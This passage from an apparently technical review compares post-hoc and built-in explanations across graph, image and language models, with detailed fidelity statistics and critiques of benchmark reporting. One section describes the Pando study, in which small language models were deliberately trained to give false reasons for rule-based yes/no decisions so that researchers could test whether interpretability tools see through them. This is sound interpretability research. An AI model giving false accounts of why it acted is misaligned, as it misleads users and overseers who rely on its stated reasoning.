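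Interactions between explainers and architectures are expected because explainers measure different things, and the architecture affects how much the difference matters. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, setting x₁ to zero changes the output by w₁x₁, which is also the Gradient×Input score for x₁. Deletion and gradients therefore produce the same explanation. They can disagree in a network with nonlinear steps, such as attention. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for graph networks. When the network is linear, deleting links is equivalent to taking gradients if both are applied layer by layer.

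The largest improvements occur where the explainer had described the standard models badly. Six of the 72 changes are gains of more than 20 points, and in all six the explainer's Fidelity AUC on the standard models was about 51 or lower. Two of the six are for Integrated Gradients on SynMol with DGCNN. Its fidelity there was 50.7, so its low agreement score for the standard models is weak evidence of which atoms they used.

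The explainers with the highest average fidelity showed gains on LRI models for both datasets, but averaging fidelity over architectures can hide failures too. The next table uses the method with the highest fidelity on the standard models of each architecture, out of the six methods that Zhu and colleagues also applied to LRI models:

| Dataset | Architecture | Explainer | Fidelity AUC | Agreement, standard | Change, LRI-Bernoulli | Change, LRI-Gaussian |
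|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynMol | EGNN | GNNLRP | 76.3 | 81.8 | −0.8 | +3.6 |
| SynMol | DGCNN | GNNLRP | 61.7 | 84.6 | −0.3 | +1.8 |
| SynMol | Point Transformer | Integrated Gradients | 72.7 | 84.2 | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| ActsTrack | EGNN | GradCAM | 93.6 | 69.4 | −0.4 | +12.9 |
| ActsTrack | DGCNN | GNNLRP | 90.4 | 86.4 | +2.8 | +2.3 |
| ActsTrack | Point Transformer | PGExplainer | 95.2 | 88.4 | +1.8 | −2.9 |

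The average gain is now 0.5 points for LRI-Bernoulli and 2.7 for LRI-Gaussian. Nearly all of LRI-Gaussian's gain comes from the comparison with GradCAM on EGNN. GNNLRP's fidelity on EGNN is only 0.1 points lower than GradCAM's, and using GNNLRP instead would make the average gain 0.9 points for LRI-Bernoulli and 1.3 for LRI-Gaussian.

These small gains weaken the argument from post-hoc agreement. In most cases, the explainers with the best evidence of faithfulness showed that standard models already agreed well with the annotation, and that LRI models agreed only slightly better. This evidence is weaker for SynMol with DGCNN, where the best fidelity was only 61.7, perhaps because those models handle molecules with missing atoms badly. High scores on standard models also leave less room for improvement, although the built-in explanations of LRI-Gaussian models score above 91 in all six settings.

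### What the printed spreads measure

For 39 of the 40 averaged scores, the ± value is the sum of the three standard deviations over seeds, such as the 9.5 for GNNLRP on standard SynMol models. The exception is PGExplainer on ActsTrack with LRI-Bernoulli, where the deviations add up to 0.14 but the table lists 0.18, which is the value for LRI-Gaussian.

This sum doesn't measure how much the architectures differ. The standard deviation between GNNLRP's three scores is 19.0 points on standard SynMol models, twice the printed sum. On LRI-Gaussian models, the standard deviation is 20.5, although the printed sum falls to 4.2. The explainer is more stable from seed to seed on these models but just as dependent on the architecture. The sum can also overstate the difference between architectures. For Integrated Gradients on LRI-Gaussian SynMol models, the sum is 9.8, while the three scores have a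 standard deviation of 3.3.

The sum of the standard deviations also doesn't measure the uncertainty of the average. Adding architectures should make the average more certain, but the sum grows with each one. Ten architectures with a standard deviation of 3 points each would give a printed value of 30.

The deviations for GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on LRI models are probably on a scale from 0 to 1. They range from 0.01 to 0.38, while the same methods' deviations on standard models range from 1.6 to 39.8. The best evidence for the difference in scale is GNNExplainer's results on ActsTrack. Its deviations for the three architectures are 4.41, 4.05 and 2.61 on standard models and 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02 on LRI-Bernoulli models. Multiplying the second set by 100 gives 4, 4 and 2, which is close to the first set. Anyone who combined the results by weighting each score by the inverse of its variance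 would give the scores on LRI models 10,000 times too much weight.

### Explainer rankings on other architectures

In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022) point out that several earlier benchmarks tested explainers on only one architecture, so they can't show the effect of architecture. Longa and colleagues tested twelve explainers on eight graph architectures and six datasets. According to He and colleagues, these tests found the Graph Isomorphism Network much harder to explain than the simpler Graph Convolutional Network, on which most explainers are tested. Longa and colleagues left out transformers, so their results don't cover models like Point Transformer.

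*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that includes transformers, though only for images. It applied 13 post-hoc methods to eight trained classifiers, using the same 1,000 photographs throughout. One classifier, ResNet-50, was a convolutional network, which builds up its representation from small neighbouring regions. The others were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them through attention, or hybrids of the two designs.

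One of their tests, the Pointing Game, records how often the pixel with the highest importance score falls inside a box around the object. A random pixel does so about 61% of the time. Grad-CAM succeeded on 98% of images with ResNet-50 but only 55% with EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure to linear attention spreading features more evenly over the image, which causes Grad-CAM's scores to peak sharply in the wrong place.

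Across all pairs of classifiers, the average rank correlation between the methods' rankings was 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Between ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer, it was 0.17. A method's rank on a convolutional network is therefore weak evidence of how it will rank on a transformer.

A stricter measure, the share of total importance inside the object's exact outline, gave a different ranking but confirmed Grad-CAM's failure. A random explanation would score 0.18. On three of the transformers and hybrids, Grad-CAM scored 1.00 in the Pointing Game but between 0.51 and 0.60 on this measure. VarGrad, which uses the variance of gradients under added noise, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight classifiers. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM scored only 0.27.

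The same calculation for the six explainers on Zhu and colleagues' standard models gives average rank correlations of −0.03 on SynMol and −0.07 on ActsTrack. Knowing which explainer agrees best with the annotation on one architecture therefore doesn't help to choose one for another. On LRI-Gaussian models, the correlations rise to 0.85 on SynMol and 0.50 on ActsTrack. Without GNNExplainer, which comes last on all three architectures, the ActsTrack correlation drops to 0.13, but the SynMol correlation is still 0.80. LRI-Gaussian training therefore seems to make the ranking of explainers more consistent across architectures on SynMol. Six explainers and three architectures give only a rough estimate, and PGExplainer's failures contribute to the agreement.

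Nishankar and colleagues used public classifiers rather than training their own. These range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so some of the differences may come from size. They also ran the main comparison with one random seed. Their study provides evidence about how far explainer rankings transfer, but it doesn't test whether self-interpretable training improves explanations, because it doesn't compare standard with self-interpretable models.

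### Reporting an effect that varies

The simplest remedy is to report the change for each architecture, with an interval calculated across seeds. For GradCAM on ActsTrack with LRI-Gaussian, approximate 95% intervals run from 8.9 to 16.9 points on EGNN, from −12.1 to −4.4 on DGCNN and from 3.4 to 8.4 on Point Transformer. These intervals show that the direction of the effect depends on the architecture.

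Medians help when one extreme result distorts the mean. PGExplainer gains 15.9 points on average across the three architectures, but its median gain is 1.8. Integrated Gradients gains 6.4 points on average on SynMol with LRI-Bernoulli, but its median gain is zero. Nine of the 24 medians are negative, compared with four of the means. Nishankar and colleagues report a more extreme example from a test of how much explanations change when an image changes slightly. For Grad-CAM++ on one classifier, the mean over 100 images was 276 and the median was 0.71, because a single image produced a value of about 23,000.

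A median can hide a large drop on one architecture. With LRI-Bernoulli on ActsTrack, GNNExplainer has a median gain of 8.8 points, but its score on EGNN falls by 19.2. With only three architectures, the median is just the middle result, so it should be reported alongside the individual results.

With more architectures, a linear mixed-effects model can estimate both the average effect and how much it varies. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, recommend such models for comparing machine-learning systems under varying training conditions. A version for this experiment could be

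score = μₑ + βₑL + uₐₑ + vₐₑL + wₘ + error.

Here e is the explainer, a is the architecture and m is the individual trained model. L is 1 for an LRI model and 0 for a standard one. The fixed effects μₑ and βₑ are the explainer's average score on standard models and the average change in its score on LRI models. The rest are random effects, which the analysis treats as draws from a wider population. The term uₐₑ allows an explainer's usual score to differ between architectures, and vₐₑ allows the effect of LRI training to differ between them. Several explainers were applied to each trained model, so wₘ captures any shift their scores share, which an unusual seed may cause.

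A likelihood ratio test checks whether LRI training has an effect by comparing how well the model fits the scores with and without βₑ. The variance of vₐₑ is just as important, because if it is large compared with βₑ, the average effect doesn't reliably predict the effect on another architecture. Hagmann and colleagues also use interaction terms to check whether one system's advantage depends on properties of the test data. Here, such a term could show whether LRI training helps more on molecules with large decisive groups.

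Three architectures are too few to estimate that variance well. *Fixed or random?*, a simulation study from ecology, cites a rule of thumb of at least five groups, sometimes eight, and notes that recommendations in other fields range from 10 to 50. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* explains that with fewer than five groups, the estimated variance may collapse to zero. The analysis would then treat the effect as identical on every architecture. *Should I use fixed effects or random effects* (Gomes, 2022) found in simulations that having few groups had little influence on fixed-effect estimates, so it may still be possible to estimate an average effect without being able to estimate how much it varies. With three architectures, the safer choice is to treat architecture as a fixed effect and estimate a separate change for each.

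Even with eight architectures, a comparison can detect only large differences between methods. Nishankar and colleagues compared eleven methods across eight classifiers, and two methods had to differ by 5.34 places in average rank for the difference to be statistically significant.

GradCAM gains an average of 3.5 points on ActsTrack with LRI-Gaussian, but the uncertainty in that average depends on which architectures it is meant to describe. For the three architectures tested, variation between seeds gives a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 5.4 points, so the average gain is probably real. If the three are treated as a random sample of architectures, the interval widens to about −23 to +30.

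By the second calculation, only two of the 24 averages have intervals that exclude zero. They are the gains of Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients on ActsTrack with LRI-Gaussian. Each gain is about 8.2 points, with an interval from roughly 0.3 to 16. The two methods behave almost identically there, so this is effectively one result, and one such result among 24 could easily be chance. Zhu and colleagues also chose architectures that scientists use widely instead of choosing at random, so even these intervals understate the uncertainty for an architecture outside the benchmark.

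## Results from image and language models

Zhu and colleagues compared built-in explanations with post-hoc ones, and also compared how the same post-hoc methods perform on standard and LRI models. Researchers have also made both comparisons for image and language models that work quite differently from LRI. They rarely know which features are decisive, so most test how well an explanation predicts a model's response when part of the input is missing.

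### Deleting patches from photographs

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, examined networks that sort the photographs of the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. Their in-domain single-deletion score takes four steps:

1. Divide the photograph into 16 patches.
2. Blank out one patch at a time and record how far the network's output for the correct category drops.
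3. Add up the importance scores within each patch.
4. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 drops, and average it over all photographs.

With n items and no ties, the Spearman correlation equals

1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of item i. If an explanation of a four-patch image swaps the second and third patches, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Only the order counts, so a network can't gain an advantage by producing larger outputs, and scores for different networks are comparable.

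Because ordinary photographs don't contain blank patches, Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned every network on images half of which lacked one randomly chosen patch. This matches the test, which compares a whole image with one missing a patch. Unlike the fine-tuning in *GInX-Eval*, it produces a single network that can be used for all explanation methods. Fine-tuning helped ResNet-50 handle blank patches. Its accuracy with the most damaging patch missing rose from 41.9% to 54.0%, while its accuracy on whole images changed only from 76.1% to 76.9%.

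The score measures sensitive features rather than decisive ones. If a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, an explanation that marks the snow will score well. The test can also miss features that duplicate each other, because it never deletes two patches together.

Hesse and colleagues tested 23 methods, 19 of them post-hoc methods applied to ResNet-50. The best of these 19, a version of Integrated Gradients with a different baseline, scored 0.255. Grad-CAM scored 0.236, ordinary Integrated Gradients 0.196 and Gradient×Input 0.070. Two self-interpretable networks scored higher with their built-in explanations. A ResNet-50 rebuilt according to *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) scored 0.314, and BagNet-33 scored 0.797.

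BagNet-33 computes the evidence for each category separately in small windows of a photograph, each 33 pixels wide, and averages the results. Its built-in explanation is a map of this evidence. Blanking out a patch affects only the windows that overlap it, so the drop in output is close to the evidence the map shows there. The single-deletion test therefore suits BagNet almost perfectly. BagNet's high score is good evidence that the map is faithful, but the evidence in a window may still come from background such as snow. BagNet also classified only 68.4% of the photographs correctly after fine-tuning, 8.5 percentage points less than ResNet-50.

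The same three researchers had already built *FunnyBirds* (2023), a set of computer-generated bird pictures in which known body parts define each class. Its single-deletion test removes one part at a time and compares the resulting drops in the network's output with the importance scores. A network may recognise a species by its beak alone, so knowing which parts define each class does not make this a test of decisive features.

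Hesse and colleagues list *FunnyBirds* scores from 0.479 to 0.587 for the 19 post-hoc methods, with Integrated Gradients first. The rank correlation between these scores and those for photographs is about 0.67, so the two tests broadly agree on which post-hoc methods are more faithful. Individual methods can still change rank considerably. For example, RISE, which masks random parts of an image, came second on the birds and seventh on the photographs.

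### How a B-cos network explains its output

B-cos networks have no separate component that scores the input. Instead, they replace the basic operation of an ordinary network. An ordinary neuron multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, which gives wᵀx. A B-cos neuron has a weight vector w of length 1 and computes

output = wᵀx × |cos(x, w)|^(B−1).

The cosine is 1 when the input points in the same direction as the weights and 0 when the two are at right angles, so the neuron responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights. The constant B, often set to 2, controls how much a mismatch reduces the output.

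For any particular input, the cosines are just numbers, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix W(x), and the output of the whole network is

f(x) = W(x)x.

The built-in explanation scores each pixel by multiplying its value by its weight in W(x). B-cos networks have no bias terms, the constants that ordinary neurons add to their output, so the scores add up exactly to the network's output. Training rewards a large output for the correct class, which the network can produce only if its weights align with the input in every layer. As a result, the weights in W(x) often look like the object.

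Scores that add up exactly to the output do not necessarily predict the effect of deleting an input value. For example, a neuron with B = 2, weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (4, 2.5) has a weighted sum of 4.4, a cosine of 0.933 and an output of 4.10. The built-in explanation divides this output into 2.24 for the first value and 1.87 for the second. But setting the first value to zero lowers the output by 2.50, while setting the second to zero lowers it by 2.66. Deletion reverses the order because it also changes the cosine, which the built-in explanation treats as fixed. Integrated Gradients, starting from zero, gives scores of 1.53 and 2.58, which also add up to 4.10 but rank the two values in the same order as deletion.

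The single-neuron example may explain why the B-cos ResNet-50 scored only 0.06 above the best post-hoc method on Hesse and colleagues' test, though a deep network may not behave like one neuron. BagNet avoids this problem because the evidence in one window doesn't depend on what is in the others.

### Post-hoc methods on B-cos and standard networks

In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied the same post-hoc methods to B-cos networks and to standard networks with the same architectures. They arranged nine photographs of different classes in a 3 × 3 grid, generated an explanation for each class, and measured the share of positive importance that fell on the photograph of that class. An explanation that spread its scores evenly would get 11%. For transformers they used 2 × 2 grids, where an even spread would get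 25%.

This is a coarse test of decisive features. The right photograph determines the answer, but every pixel in it counts equally, so an explanation gets full marks for highlighting the snow around the husky. The table gives results for six of the architectures, in per cent:

| Architecture | Built-in explanation | Integrated Gradients, B-cos network | Integrated Gradients, standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
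| VGG-11 | 85.6 | 59.2 | 21.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 26.9 |
| DenseNet-169 | 91.8 | 42.5 | 24.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 69.6 | 31.9 | 23.1 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 74.6 | 55.2 | 42.1 |
| ViT-B with convolutional first layers | 86.5 | 57.9 | 42.0 |

Integrated Gradients scored 9 to 38 points higher on the B-cos network in all 23 pairs of networks that Böhle and colleagues tested. Its gains on LRI models were much less consistent. The built-in explanations still scored 12 to 49 points higher than Integrated Gradients on the same B-cos networks.

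The gain may have more to do with Integrated Gradients than with the networks. On the standard ResNet-50, that method placed 73% of the positive importance on the eight wrong photographs. If that were accurate, most of the network's evidence for "husky" would come from pictures of other things. But Grad-CAM, which examines only a late stage of the network, did well in the same tests. This suggests that the networks were responding to the right photograph and that Integrated Gradients failed to show it. Böhle and colleagues tested two architectures in detail and report that the other post-hoc methods also did consistently better on B-cos networks.

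Some of the improvement may come from leaving out bias terms. Hesse and colleagues varied the design of ordinary networks and repeated the single-deletion test. Removing batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values during training and adds its own constants, raised the scores of every post-hoc method they tested on ResNet-50. Removing the remaining bias terms raised nearly all of them further. Accuracy fell from 76.9% to 75.1% after the first removal and to 73.3% after the second. VGG-16 showed the same pattern, while making a ResNet deeper lowered the scores.

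None of these networks produces a built-in explanation, yet post-hoc explanations were more faithful for some than for others. Böhle and colleagues trained standard networks without bias terms only to compare accuracy, and used public networks with bias terms for the grid test. Testing Integrated Gradients on the bias-free networks would have shown how much of its gain depends on the B-cos operation itself.

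A more controlled experiment changed only the constant B in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. As B rose, the built-in explanations concentrated more on the right photograph, while accuracy fell from 93.8% at B = 1.25 to 92.4% at B = 2.5. This result links the alignment of the weights to better built-in explanations, but the experiment did not include post-hoc methods.

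Böhle and colleagues also found faithful explanations that marked features unrelated to the label. Some of their networks drew positive evidence for every class from the edges of the image and used the object as evidence against all the wrong classes. The built-in explanations correctly highlighted the edges. To get explanations that highlighted the object, they changed the training targets so that training no longer rewarded pushing the scores for wrong classes far below zero. In this case, the better-looking explanations reflected a change in how the networks worked.

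### Language models with known decision rules

For most of a language model's answers, nobody knows which features were decisive. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models to follow known rules. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to answer yes or no to descriptions with ten named fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car, given details such as its colour and horsepower. Each copy was trained to follow a randomly generated decision tree that used between one and four of the fields. Zhong and colleagues kept only the models that followed their rule on more than 95% of validation examples.

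A third of the models learned only to answer. Another third also learned to state the true rule as their reason, and the rest learned to give a false reason based on fields the rule did not use. For example, a model might refuse a request because logging was on, but cite the user's trust score.

To test an explanation, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 ten inputs with the model's answers, along with the output of one interpretability tool. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule, and GPT-4.1 used it to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. They also checked whether the proposed rule named the right fields, using the F1 score, which penalises both missing fields and wrong ones. The table gives averages in per cent, with the accuracy of the predictions before the slash and the F1 score after it:

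| Information besides the ten answers | Models trained without reasons | Models trained on true reasons | Models trained on false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 / 61.6 | 73.0 / 60.1 | 75.0 / 64.2 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 / 65.7 | 81.8 / 80.5 | 73.1 / 56.2 |
| Gradients | 77.9 / 73.6 | 75.8 / 71.4 | 77.6 / 73.7 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 / 78.4 | 79.4 / 75.7 | 78.7 / 75.6 |

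Gradient-based methods were the only class of tools that consistently helped. One of them, relevance patching, uses modified rules to pass importance back through the layers. The other tools included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values into simpler features, and circuit tracing, which follows the influence of such features through the model. Neither reliably improved on the ten answers alone.

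*Pando* measures both kinds of feature. The F1 score compares the proposed rule with the fields that decide the correct label, while the accuracy score tests predictions of the model's answers. The two kinds of feature are close because the models follow their rules well. Gradients helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting answers, since a prediction also requires the exact thresholds, such as how much horsepower is enough.

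To see why gradients worked, Zhong and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in each tool's scores in one scenario depended on whether a field was in the rule, after accounting for which field it was and what value it had. The share was 55.5% for relevance patching and 19.0% for ordinary gradients, but at most 2.3% for the other tools they analysed. Some of those other tools' scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, whether or not the model used it.

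The stated reasons are built-in explanations in a loose sense, because the models learned to produce them along with their answers. True reasons were at least as useful as any post-hoc tool, but false ones were worse than having no explanation. Both groups of models were highly accurate, so training a model to explain itself does not make the explanation faithful. An LRI classifier receives its input through the noise that the explanation describes, but in *Pando* the model gives its reason after its answer, and nothing makes the answer depend on the reason.

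In the table, relevance patching, a post-hoc method, predicted answers about equally well whether the models had learned to give true reasons, false reasons or none. Its F1 score was 2.7 points lower for true reasons than for no reasons, a difference within the uncertainty. Learning to state the decisive features therefore did not make them easier for the post-hoc method to find. Each model had newly drawn rules, so small differences between the columns may reflect how hard the rules were.

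These models suit interpretability tools because they have few fields, clear labels and simple rules. Yet the best tool added less than five points of accuracy for models trained without reasons. When the rules had four fields, no method predicted more than 61% of those models' answers.

### A language model built around its explanations

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tried to make the output depend on the explanation by design. Andreas Madsen had also led *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, which proposed training models so that their explanations become faithful. The new work sets two conditions for a faithful explanation:

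- Agreement: the importance scores predict, within a chosen tolerance, how much the output changes when someone alters the input or an internal value.
- Validity: the model has learned during training to handle alterations of that kind.

The single-deletion score for photographs works the same way. Fine-tuning the model on images with missing patches makes the score valid, and the rank correlation measures a loose form of agreement.

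Steerling-8B, the model that Madsen and colleagues built, is a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters. It learns to restore words that a mask symbol has replaced, rather than always predicting the next word. The mask therefore comes to mean "no information here", so replacing a word with the mask is a natural way to remove it. Madsen and colleagues score the words of a prompt using Integrated Gradients with the mask as the baseline.

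This satisfies validity for replacing a word with the mask, but less clearly for Integrated Gradients. That method also evaluates the model at points partway between the mask and the word, while training includes only the two ends. Integrated Gradients usually varies all the words together, so only the sum of its scores has to match the effect of masking them all. If it varies one word at a time, each word's score equals the effect of masking that word, apart from numerical error.

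Steerling-8B also explains its output through concepts, which are topics or ideas that people can name. Just before the output layer, it replaces its internal representation with a sum of three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k combines about 33,000 labelled concepts, u combines concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so each part's contribution to a word's score can be calculated exactly.

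Madsen and colleagues found that concepts, rather than the remainder, made up 87.6% of the total absolute size of these contributions before instruction tuning and 89.3% afterwards. Both figures include the unlabelled concepts, so a user may be able to name much less than 89% of what influenced a word. A language model scored the labelled concepts on whether they favoured suitable words, and the average was 3.77 out of 5 before instruction tuning and 3.81 afterwards. The measure of overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts worsened from 1.55 to 2.86.

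All these measures improved as computing power increased a thousandfold across a series of smaller models. The loss of ability was moderate. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests before instruction tuning, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size that had used two to 16 times as much computing power.

These results concern the model's internal concepts, so they don't measure an input's decisive or sensitive features. They also don't compare the built-in word scores with post-hoc ones, or a post-hoc method's explanations of Steerling-8B with its explanations of a standard model.

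After the first stage of training, Madsen and colleagues tested interventions on concepts. They added a concept's direction to the model's internal values in earlier layers, which should have made the text express that concept. The quality of the text dropped, and roughly a third of the rarer concepts never became active, however strong the intervention. This failure shows why validity matters, because the formula for each concept's contribution was exact but training had not included such interventions. Madsen and colleagues then included the interventions in a further stage of training. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average strength of the intended concept in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and the quality of the text rose from 0.97 to 1.06.

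## Whether self-interpretable models use the features they display

Many self-interpretable graph networks consist of a selector, which scores the nodes or links of a graph, and a classifier, which predicts the label from the result. LRI's interpreter is a selector of this kind. Even when the classifier works from what the explanation displays, the explanation isn't guaranteed to be faithful, because the selector takes the whole graph as input and its choice of what to display can itself carry information about the label. In many designs, the classifier also receives some of the undisplayed part.

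### Built-in explanations compared with random ones

*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) tested four self-interpretable graph neural networks. GISST learns an importance score for every link and is penalized for using many links. The other three, ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN, compare a graph with learned prototypes, which are internal representations of typical training examples, and display the parts that match best.

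Two of the datasets, BBBP and MUTAG, contain real molecules. The label in BBBP is whether a compound can pass from the blood into the brain, and in MUTAG it is whether the compound causes mutations. The other two, Ba2Motif and BaMS, are synthetic. In Ba2Motif the label depends on whether a graph contains a house-shaped motif or a ring of five nodes, and in BaMS it depends on whether exactly two of three motifs are present.

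All four tasks have two classes, so the fidelity measures in this study reduce to counting changed predictions. Few should change when the model receives only the displayed subgraph, and many when it receives only the rest. A third measure also registers changes in probability that leave the predicted class the same:

unfaithfulness = 1 − exp(−KL(p(Y | G) ‖ p(Y | E))),

where G is the whole graph, E is the displayed subgraph and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predicted distributions.

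Christiansen and colleagues repeated each measurement with random subgraphs of the same size. The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed when the model received only the displayed subgraph, followed by the percentage for a random one:

| Model | BBBP | MUTAG | Ba2Motif | BaMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GISST | 29 / 21 | 31 / 41 | 14 / 32 | 20 / 27 |
| PIGNN+P | 7 / 20 | 26 / 59 | 59 / 50 | 54 / 54 |
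| PIGNN+T | 14 / 22 | 40 / 51 | 21 / 57 | 46 / 56 |
| ProtGNN | 14 / 23 | 10 / 18 | – | – |

The synthetic-data results exclude ProtGNN because it classified those graphs badly. The built-in explanation beats the random one in 11 of the 14 cases, but on all three measures in only six. Several gaps are smaller than the variation between runs, and the MUTAG test sets contain only about 19 molecules.

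Faithfulness depends heavily on the dataset. PIGNN+P has the most sufficient explanations on BBBP and the least sufficient ones on Ba2Motif, where it classifies every graph correctly. On Ba2Motif, removing the displayed subgraph changes only 1% of its predictions, while removing a random subgraph changes 50%. So the network must rely mostly on something it doesn't display.

The random baseline also shows that some scores only look good. On MUTAG, random subgraphs get an unfaithfulness of 0.00, the same seemingly perfect score as ProtGNN.

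Christiansen and colleagues suggest that prototype networks lose faithfulness when they map prototypes back to nodes and links in the input, which is an inexact step. An explanation in terms of the prototypes themselves would be faithful, because the prediction follows from how well the graph matches them.

### How undisplayed features reach the classifier

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, identify four design choices that let the rest of the graph influence the classifier:

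- The selector gives unimportant links low scores instead of zero, so the classifier still receives weakened messages through them.
- The classifier combines the representations of all nodes at the end, including nodes outside the explanation.
- The classifier starts from the selector's internal representations, which already mix each node with its neighbours.
- Some layers connect distant nodes directly, for instance through an extra node linked to all the others.

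The networks GSAT, GISST and RAGE all have the first two faults. Their explanations scored between 23 and 64 on four datasets, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines sufficiency and necessity.

Repairing the faults improved faithfulness only sometimes. Limiting the final step to displayed nodes raised GSAT's faithfulness by 2 to 6 points on three datasets and left it unchanged on the fourth. Setting low scores to exactly zero raised RAGE's faithfulness from 33 to 46 on two datasets, but it made GSAT's training fail on two others, and accuracy on one of them fell from 92% to 53%. Even a classifier with none of these faults can change its prediction when irrelevant nodes change, because the selector may then display something else.

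These scores also depend on the measure of faithfulness. A common test of necessity deletes each displayed link with a fixed probability, so adding useless links to the explanation doesn't change the chance of deleting a decisive one. When the explanation of a GSAT model grew from 30% to 90% of the links, its necessity on this test barely changed, from 18 to 21. Azzolin and colleagues instead delete a fixed number of links, which is less likely to include a decisive one when the explanation is large. On their test, necessity fell from 54 to 34 as the explanation grew.

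One of their theorems favours self-interpretable models. It applies to ordinary graph networks that are injective, meaning they never map different inputs to the same internal representation. Every part of a graph has some effect on such a network's output, so the only perfectly faithful explanation of a classification is the whole graph. That explanation is useless, and a post-hoc method can give a better one only by making it less faithful. A network with a separate selector, however, can in principle ignore everything outside a small subgraph.

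Another theorem shows that a model that displays exactly the right subgraph may still fail on new data if its prediction can change with the rest of the graph and the rest is different in that data. In experiments with three networks, predictions changed less between familiar and unfamiliar data when explanations were both more faithful and closer to the right subgraph (correlation −0.83).

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, examine the first of the four faults more closely. If the selector's scores are probabilities of keeping each link, the model's prediction should be an average over all the subgraphs S that could result:

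F(α) = Σ_S f(S) ∏_{e in S} αₑ ∏_{e not in S} (1 − αₑ),

where f is the classifier and αₑ is the probability of keeping link e. Existing networks instead run the classifier once on a "soft" graph, in which each message is multiplied by the score of its link.

Even in a simple network, a soft graph can give a different result from a graph whose links are either present or absent. Suppose a value travels along a link and back again, and the link's score is 0.5. The soft graph halves the value twice, leaving 0.25 of it. If the link is instead present half the time and absent otherwise, the value returns in full half the time, so on average 0.5 of it returns. A selector trained on soft graphs therefore receives misleading feedback about which links to keep.

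Chen and colleagues also randomly altered the selector's scores and measured how much the predictions changed. On two datasets, GSAT's predictions changed only a third to a half as much as those of a simulated model that averages over sampled subgraphs. This suggests that GSAT's predictions depend too little on its explanations. But they altered all the scores at once, so the test doesn't show whether the predictions depended on the high-scoring links in particular.

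Two proposed remedies are GMT-sam, which averages predictions over sampled subgraphs during training, and GMT-lin, which applies the link scores in only one round of message passing. On SynMol, the scores for agreement with the annotation were 96.2 for GMT-lin, 93.9 for GMT-sam and 89.2 for LRI-Bernoulli. On ActsTrack, they were 77.5, 75.6 and 74.4, respectively. Better agreement with the annotation doesn't establish that the explanations became more faithful.

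### When the smallest explanation has zero faithfulness

Even when a classifier sees only the displayed subgraph, that subgraph may be an incomplete explanation, because training favours small subgraphs. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues prove that the training objectives of GISST, GSAT, LRI and GMT favour the smallest subgraph that leads to the same prediction. The proof assumes that the model is perfectly accurate, that every score is at one of two extremes, and that the classifier would also label any subgraph correctly.

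They measure sufficiency and necessity by changing parts of the graph at random:

Suf = exp(−share of changes outside the explanation that alter the prediction)

Nec = 1 − exp(−share of changes to the explanation that alter the prediction)

Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of sufficiency (Suf) and necessity (Nec), 2 × Suf × Nec / (Suf + Nec), so it is zero if either is zero.

If a model answers "yes" whenever a graph contains at least one link, the smallest explanation of its answer for a triangle is any one of the three links. Changing the other two links never alters the answer, so Suf = exp(0) = 1. Deleting the displayed link doesn't alter the answer either, because two links remain, so Nec = 1 − exp(0) = 0 and faithfulness is therefore zero. Necessity would be above zero only if the explanation contained all three links.

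This zero makes the explanation look worse than it is. The displayed link does justify the answer, and the explanation omits only two others that would have justified it equally well. Similarly, if a molecule has two carbonyl groups, a chemist might be content to see one of them. The scale also keeps scores low. Even if every change to the explanation altered the prediction, Nec would be only 1 − e⁻¹ = 0.63, and faithfulness could not exceed 0.77.

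The smallest explanation can be more misleading when the label depends on the whole graph. Suppose a model answers "yes" only if no node is isolated, and its input has three nodes, two of them linked. The answer is "no" because of the third node. But any node taken by itself is isolated, so each of the three counts as a smallest explanation, and the model may display one of the linked nodes. For "yes" answers, the smallest explanation is a single link, as it is for a model that only checks whether a link exists, so a reader can't tell from these explanations which of the two rules a model follows.

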